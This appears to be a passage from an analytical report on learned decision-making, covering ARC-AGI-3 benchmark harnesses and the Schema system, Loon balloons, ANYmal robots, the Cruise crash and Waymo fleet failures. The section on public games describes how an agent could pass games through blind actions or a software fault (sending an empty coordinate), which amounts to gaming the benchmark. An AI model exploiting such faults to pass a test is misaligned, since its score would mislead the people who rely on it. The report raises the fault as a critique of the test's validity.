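OpenAI argues that benchmarks measure a model together with its settings, and that it enabled the same settings it uses in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its standardised approach leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had accessed the model through an older interface that lacked some features.

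Tests before the launch had already given ARC Prize a reason to distrust harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other games. On a variant of one game, TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that such results measure the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

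That objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning adds no game-specific strategy. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. It keeps the standard one because it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

Both the model and the harness contributed to the gains. In the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, and a change in memory can't explain that rise unless ARC Prize also altered the harness. At maximum effort, preserving GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning then added another 36 points. Which model is better at learning an unfamiliar game also depends on the memory the harness allows. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when both depend on their notes, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores slightly higher when each has the form of memory that suits it best.

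### Writing the rules as a program

Many successful systems write down the rules they discover in a form precise enough to test. In Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, a language model writes its theory of the game as a program. Given the current situation and an action, the program predicts the next grid. The model can use four operations in whatever order it likes:

1. **Hypothesise.** It writes code that picks out the objects in the grid and specifies what each action does to them.
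2. **Certify.** The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions.
3. **Plan.** The harness searches within the program for actions that lead to a target. The model chooses the target, which may be the end of the level or a situation that would test a doubtful rule.
4. **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

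On the third level of LS20, for example, the program predicts that an orange key will stay orange, but the key touches a marker and turns blue. The harness abandons the rest of the plan, and the model can then add a rule about colour. Bayes' rule provides no way to introduce a new variable, but a language model can propose one from its general knowledge. This is easier because the designers restricted the games to familiar ideas such as colour and rotation.

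With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness in which it could also keep notes and run programs. Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time and tested each version on the ten longest games, using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
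| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

Removing the check during action hurt performance the most. On the second level of LS20, an agent without this check assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

In the same case, certification cannot rule out a program that wrongly treats stations as reusable, because that program agrees with every past move until the agent returns to a station. An accurate program also does not guarantee good decisions. On the fifth level, the version without search had a program that reproduced all 252 recorded moves, but the model planned its routes itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

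These checks are so effective partly because the games contain no chance. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one wrong prediction proves that the program is wrong. In a noisy environment, even a correct program would make some wrong predictions, and the agent would again have to trade false alarms against delay.

Other systems use the same approach, including Retrodict, which is listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Retrodict must show that a proposed rule accounts for the recorded history before it takes any more actions. It scored 99.9% on the public games.

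#### Notes, files and shorthand

Astra reached 99.9% on the private games without running any code of its own, but its notes were close to code. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. In others it recorded coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. Opus 4.8 scored about 14 points lower with prose in place of the program, so a stronger model may need an executable program less if its notes are exact and it can keep its reasoning.

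In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra built its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to model moving patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw.

A yearly competition tests whether much cheaper systems can do the same. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours, with no internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The list of rejected hypotheses helps it avoid DQN's mistake in the clothing game, which was to repeat a wrong guess. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices rather than any one component.

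Tufa Labs won the competition with a final score of 72.56%. It had also won the halfway stage in June, with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

#### Beyond ARC-AGI-3

Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on two other sets of games. One of them, DiG-bench, uses short strings of text instead of pictures. In one of its games, the agent asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify new ones, losing a life for each mistake. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of 21 games without Schema and 19 with it. Lives lost fell from 96 to 34, as the agent learned more from its questions, which carried no penalty, before risking an answer.

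MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, tests memory over a much longer period. After about 2,600 actions, the Schema agent discovered that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the model had condensed its conversation at least 20 times, the agent used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct. After about 20,000 actions, the agent's program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that kept notes in prose had 6,133 lines.

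### The public games and the private ones

*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) argued in May that an agent could pass all 25 public games without intelligent exploration. By Liew's count, a single blind action was enough for ten games, and one test action followed by another step for five more. An agent could pass eight others by repeating one action 50 to 200 times. The last two needed repeated presses of one key or a varied search. A software fault also let an agent bypass 18 games by sending an empty coordinate.

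These cannot all be ordinary wins, because each game has at least six levels and one action can complete at most one level. Liew probably counted completed first levels, software faults or both as solutions. In the game FT09, the software logged an error just before every win, and Liew acknowledges that the cause is unconfirmed.

Under the official formula, the first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the total, so an agent that passed only the first level of every such game would score less than 5%. The designers accept some lucky wins on first levels, and random play passes the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts. For later levels, they required that a million random actions not produce a win.

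Liew's conclusion that only the private games are a genuine test still holds, for the simpler reason that anyone can study the public games and build a system to suit them. ARC Prize leaves public scores off its official leaderboard, and has itself released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Schema's 99.2% is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on unseen games, though the tests on DiG-bench and MazeBench suggest that its benefits extend beyond ARC-AGI-3.

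There are 110 private games, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. They are harder than the public games and share few of their mechanisms, so a score near 100% on them cannot come from replaying solutions or using tricks specific to the public games.

Training on large numbers of imitation games might explain part of it. The technical report suggests that this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without having been given it. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3 came out scored at most 30% in the official harness. Later models may have learned from the public games or copies of them, but how much this contributed is unknown.

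### No clock and no interruptions

In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the agent acts, and the score doesn't include the time or money spent thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. An automated traffic controller could not stop the cars while it wrote and tested a program. Many of the games also have an undo action, but the controller could not take back a bad decision.

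Goal selection is also narrower than it is for the traffic controller. The agent's aim is always to win, and it has to discover only what counts as winning. No other aim competes with this one, and no event comparable to an ambulance's arrival forces the agent to abandon its plan partway through a level.

ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals. Later levels introduce new mechanisms, so an agent's model is often incomplete, but a rule it has correctly identified stays true. Schema relies on this stability because it requires a program to agree with the whole history. If a refuelling station that could previously be used only once became usable twice, no fixed rule would fit both the old and new records. The agent would have to include the time of the change in its program or decide which records to ignore.

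## Evidence from robots, balloons and driverless cars in use

Balloons, walking robots and driverless cars, unlike players of ARC-AGI-3, have to act in a world that keeps moving and is partly random. Some learned controllers have still worked well outdoors, mostly where training covered the kinds of error they encountered.

### Balloons that steer by the wind

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could only rise or sink, so to stay near its users it had to find an altitude where the wind blew the right way. Candido (2020) explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that each balloon measured the wind only at its own position and in its wake. Elsewhere, Loon relied on weather forecasts, which were not always accurate.

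Loon corrected the forecasts with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*. The method compares the forecast with the winds measured along the balloon's path, and assumes that forecast errors are similar at nearby places, altitudes and times. Suppose the forecast wind is 10 metres per second but the balloon measures 7. If forecast errors at another altitude are of similar size and have a correlation of 0.8 with errors here, the method lowers the forecast there by 2.4 metres per second, and the variance of the forecast error falls by 64%. If the correlation is only 0.1, the forecast falls by 0.3 metres per second and the variance by 1%. The controller received the corrected winds and a measure of their uncertainty, so its observation already contained a simple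 belief about the wind.

The controller learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019, Loon flew it above Peru alongside a balloon that used the company's older, hand-designed controller. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. Because a single pair of balloons is weak evidence, Loon then ran a 39-day trial over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours under the new controller. The balloons had to stay within 50 kilometres of a fixed point, at a location where the older controller was known to do very well. According to Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, the learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power. The older controller tended to move quickly towards the target and overshoot, while the learned one drifted more passively. Loon then adopted the learned controller for normal operations.

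The trial was a better test of partial observability than of unforeseen events. In Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere*, Scott Osprey of the University of Oxford says that winds above the equator follow persistent patterns for several months a year, which probably contributed to the trial's success.

The trial also does not show that the task required reinforcement learning. Pasetsky and colleagues wrote a planner that simulates the balloon's flight, adjusts its actions to improve the predicted result, and replans often. In simulation, it kept the balloon in range for up to 24% longer than Loon's learned controller, or 1.8 extra hours a day, using the same wind information. It also did well with simplified models of the wind and the balloon. However, it needed more computation during the flight than a learned controller, which does most of its computation in training. Loon closed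 in 2021, so the two were compared only in simulation.

### A walking robot with misleading vision

ANYmal, a four-legged robot, maps the height of the ground using lidar (laser scanning) or stereo cameras. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how this map can be wrong. A shiny metal floor can look like a trench, an overhead branch like a tall obstacle, and deep snow like firm ground. The most robust earlier controllers ignored vision and relied on sensing the robot's own body and joints, which made the robot slow because it had to feel its way.

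Miki and colleagues trained their controller in simulation by expert distillation, in which a teacher policy with access to the hidden state trains a student policy without it. Their teacher receives the true terrain, the friction and any outside forces on the robot. The student receives only what the real robot would sense, with noise added to the height map. It learns to copy the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain and other hidden information from its recurrent memory.

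In 60% of the student's training episodes, the noise in the map is mild. In 30%, large offsets shift the map, as can happen when the robot slips or the ground is soft. In the other 10%, heavy noise makes the map useless. The student therefore has to learn when to use the map. Its network has a gate, similar to those in a GRU, that can reduce the influence of vision when the map seems unreliable.

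Miki and colleagues tested their trained controller on a real robot without further training. When the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid, its foot sank. It lowered its estimate of the ground's height and kept the new estimate after lifting the foot. A transparent block made it estimate the ground as too low, and it corrected the estimate on contact. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair and then climbed the rest.

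Vision still helped when it was accurate. The robot reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 centimetres high, while a controller without vision began to fail often at 20 centimetres. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people. It never fell, though people had to reattach one of its shoes and change its batteries.

The student has a weakness that the tiger problem predicts. When the robot approaches a cliff, its map has a gap beyond the edge, and the policy acts as if the ground continues, so the robot may step off. Probing the ground with a foot would help, but the teacher is given the true terrain, like an expert that can see the tiger, so it never demonstrates how to gather information. Miki and colleagues suggest that a policy with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty might learn to probe.

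The foam and the transparent block were new objects, but the errors they caused resembled the noise in training. The results are strong evidence for learned observation modelling and action selection, but they do not test goal selection, because a person or a separate navigation system set the robot's direction and speed.

Robots have since become much faster. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a single policy that takes a robot over stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches using only onboard sensors and computing. The robot briefly reached 6 metres per second while dropping down from obstacles, whereas the robot in Miki and colleagues' tests walked at 1.2. A faster robot has less time to correct a mistaken map, because in a tenth of a second it travels 60 centimetres at the higher speed, compared with 12 at the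 lower one.

### The Cruise crash

Driverless cars combine learned components with maps, rules and other software, so their failures are evidence about the three stages of a decision rather than about reinforcement learning in particular.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The most detailed account is a filing by Cruise (2024), which contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent states that the car used deep learning to predict other road users' movements. Redactions hide much of the rest of the design, so it is unclear which other parts were learned.

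The table gives times in seconds relative to the Cruise car's impact with the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened | Stage of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest a collision, but the car's software considers only conflicts with its own path | Observation modelling |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, and within a second the car's tracking of her becomes intermittent | Observation modelling |
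| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead | – |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer because something is occupying the road ahead | Action selection |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact | Observation modelling |
| 1.8 | The car stops for about a twentieth of a second, then starts to pull over instead of staying put | Goal selection |
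| 1.8 to 8.8 | The car drags her about 6 metres before stopping | Action selection |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull out of traffic after many collisions but stay where it was after others, depending on what the software detected about who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it was. The problem arose because the software had lost track of the pedestrian's position. It had also lost the label "pedestrian", but that did not affect the choice, because it treated every object other than a vehicle or another large object as a possible person.

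The collision detector inferred which side of the car had been hit from the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. By then, the pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the detector put her at the side of the car. The car therefore pulled over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

A second error made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could acceptably stop, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software determined that the car still had to move. With a correct map, the car would probably have remained stopped despite misreading the impact.

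The car eventually detected that something was wrong because the pedestrian's body made one wheel turn differently from the others. This triggered a general safety check, which stopped the car. The software never detected that a person was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without this check the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Stopping for an unexplained fault therefore reduced the harm, even though the software had not identified the cause.

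The crash was an unlikely combination of events, but the software could represent most of what mattered. It had categories for people and for frontal impacts, and it could make an emergency stop. It chose the wrong response because an error in its estimate of the situation carried over into the decision stage.

Exponent concluded that the car's collision with the pedestrian might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have prevented it, but Koopman argues that a computer could have. By Exponent's own calculation, the car would have avoided her if it had requested braking the moment she landed in its lane, but it did so about half a second later. Koopman also thinks the car should have slowed down when a person was stranded in the next lane, and certainly when the Nissan hit her.

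#### What Cruise disclosed

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise representatives met regulators that day and played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections disrupted some meetings, and the representatives did not point out the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended before its car hit her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had intended to mislead regulators, but did not interview the regulators.

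The later reports also came from organisations that Cruise had hired. Smith (2024), a legal analysis, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. The detailed timings are still useful, particularly where they count against Cruise, which supplied them.

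The frequency of such crashes is much less certain. In its recall report on 950 driverless systems, Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be between about 5% and 39%, so a single crash can't establish which rate is right. Cruise based its estimate on past driving data and simulations, so the estimate depends on whether the simulations included the right events.

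### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the number of requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to congestion. Waymo does not say which parts of this process were learned.

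*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis by Stanford CIS. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

At the observation stage, the cars could recognise a dark traffic light but, judging by Waymo's later changes, had too little information about the wider power cut. This report classifies a dark light as a rare outcome, and a city-wide power cut as a hidden shift that makes many dark lights likely at once. At the goal-selection stage, a car had to choose between continuing its journey and waiting for confirmation. While it waited, its action was to stay still, often in traffic.

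Asking for help is an information-gathering action, like listening in the tiger problem, but the delay it causes depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute. They can keep up with 50 requests a minute, but at 120 the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach a worker. A procedure that works well for one car can therefore fail when the whole fleet meets the same problem.

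Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in groups. It also began giving the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. This gives the cars context they lacked, but only for a type of event that Waymo now knows about.

The 7,000 crossings do not show how well the cars performed, because Waymo did not publish how often they got stuck. There was also no similar fleet with a different fallback to compare them with in the same power cut. The company's explanation for the delays is plausible, but its account does not show how much of the congestion the cars caused, since the dark traffic lights also held up human drivers.

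### Recalls in 2026

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with situations familiar to human drivers. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Another case shows how hard it can be to correct a known fault. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past such buses. Waymo updated its software and, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued.

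In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the software update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

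The update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Nearly a year passed between the update and the new inquiry, so more incidents could have occurred even if the cars had become safer per mile. Nobody can calculate the change without the number of incidents and the distance driven before and after the update. NHTSA has not yet established the cause. The cars may have failed to recognise the bus, to choose to stop for it, or to carry out the stop, and it is not known whether a learned component was responsible.

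### Choosing a fallback

When a driverless car cannot handle a situation normally, it can stop where it is, ask a person for help, or move somewhere safer. Each response was right in one of the San Francisco cases and harmful or inadequate in another.

| Fallback | Where it was suitable | Where it caused problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay put | After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | During the power cut, when stopped cars blocked traffic |
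| Ask a person | At a few unclear junctions | During the power cut, when too many cars asked at once |
| Move out of traffic | During the power cut, once Waymo suspended its service | After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian |

The industry calls a stable stopped position a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because reaching this position does not necessarily carry the least risk. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because it was pulling over to reach such a position.

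The car also needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the penalty is 1 for blocking a lane and 1,000 for driving with a person underneath. If moving carries no other penalty, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. Being 99% sure of a harmless side impact is not nearly enough. A car that acts only on the most likely explanation makes the same mistake as an agent that opens a door after one growl.

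Walking robots can safely learn about terrain by touching it. When ANYmal misjudges a stair, it bumps its foot, corrects its estimate and carries on. A car cannot safely use contact to find out whether a person is in front of it or underneath it, so it has to get that information another way.

Koopman suggests that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision. Cruise's remote workers connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Waiting a few more seconds would have given them a chance to keep it still. Waiting for help would be much less disruptive after collisions than at dark traffic lights, because collisions are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, whereas a power cut can make a whole fleet request help within minutes.
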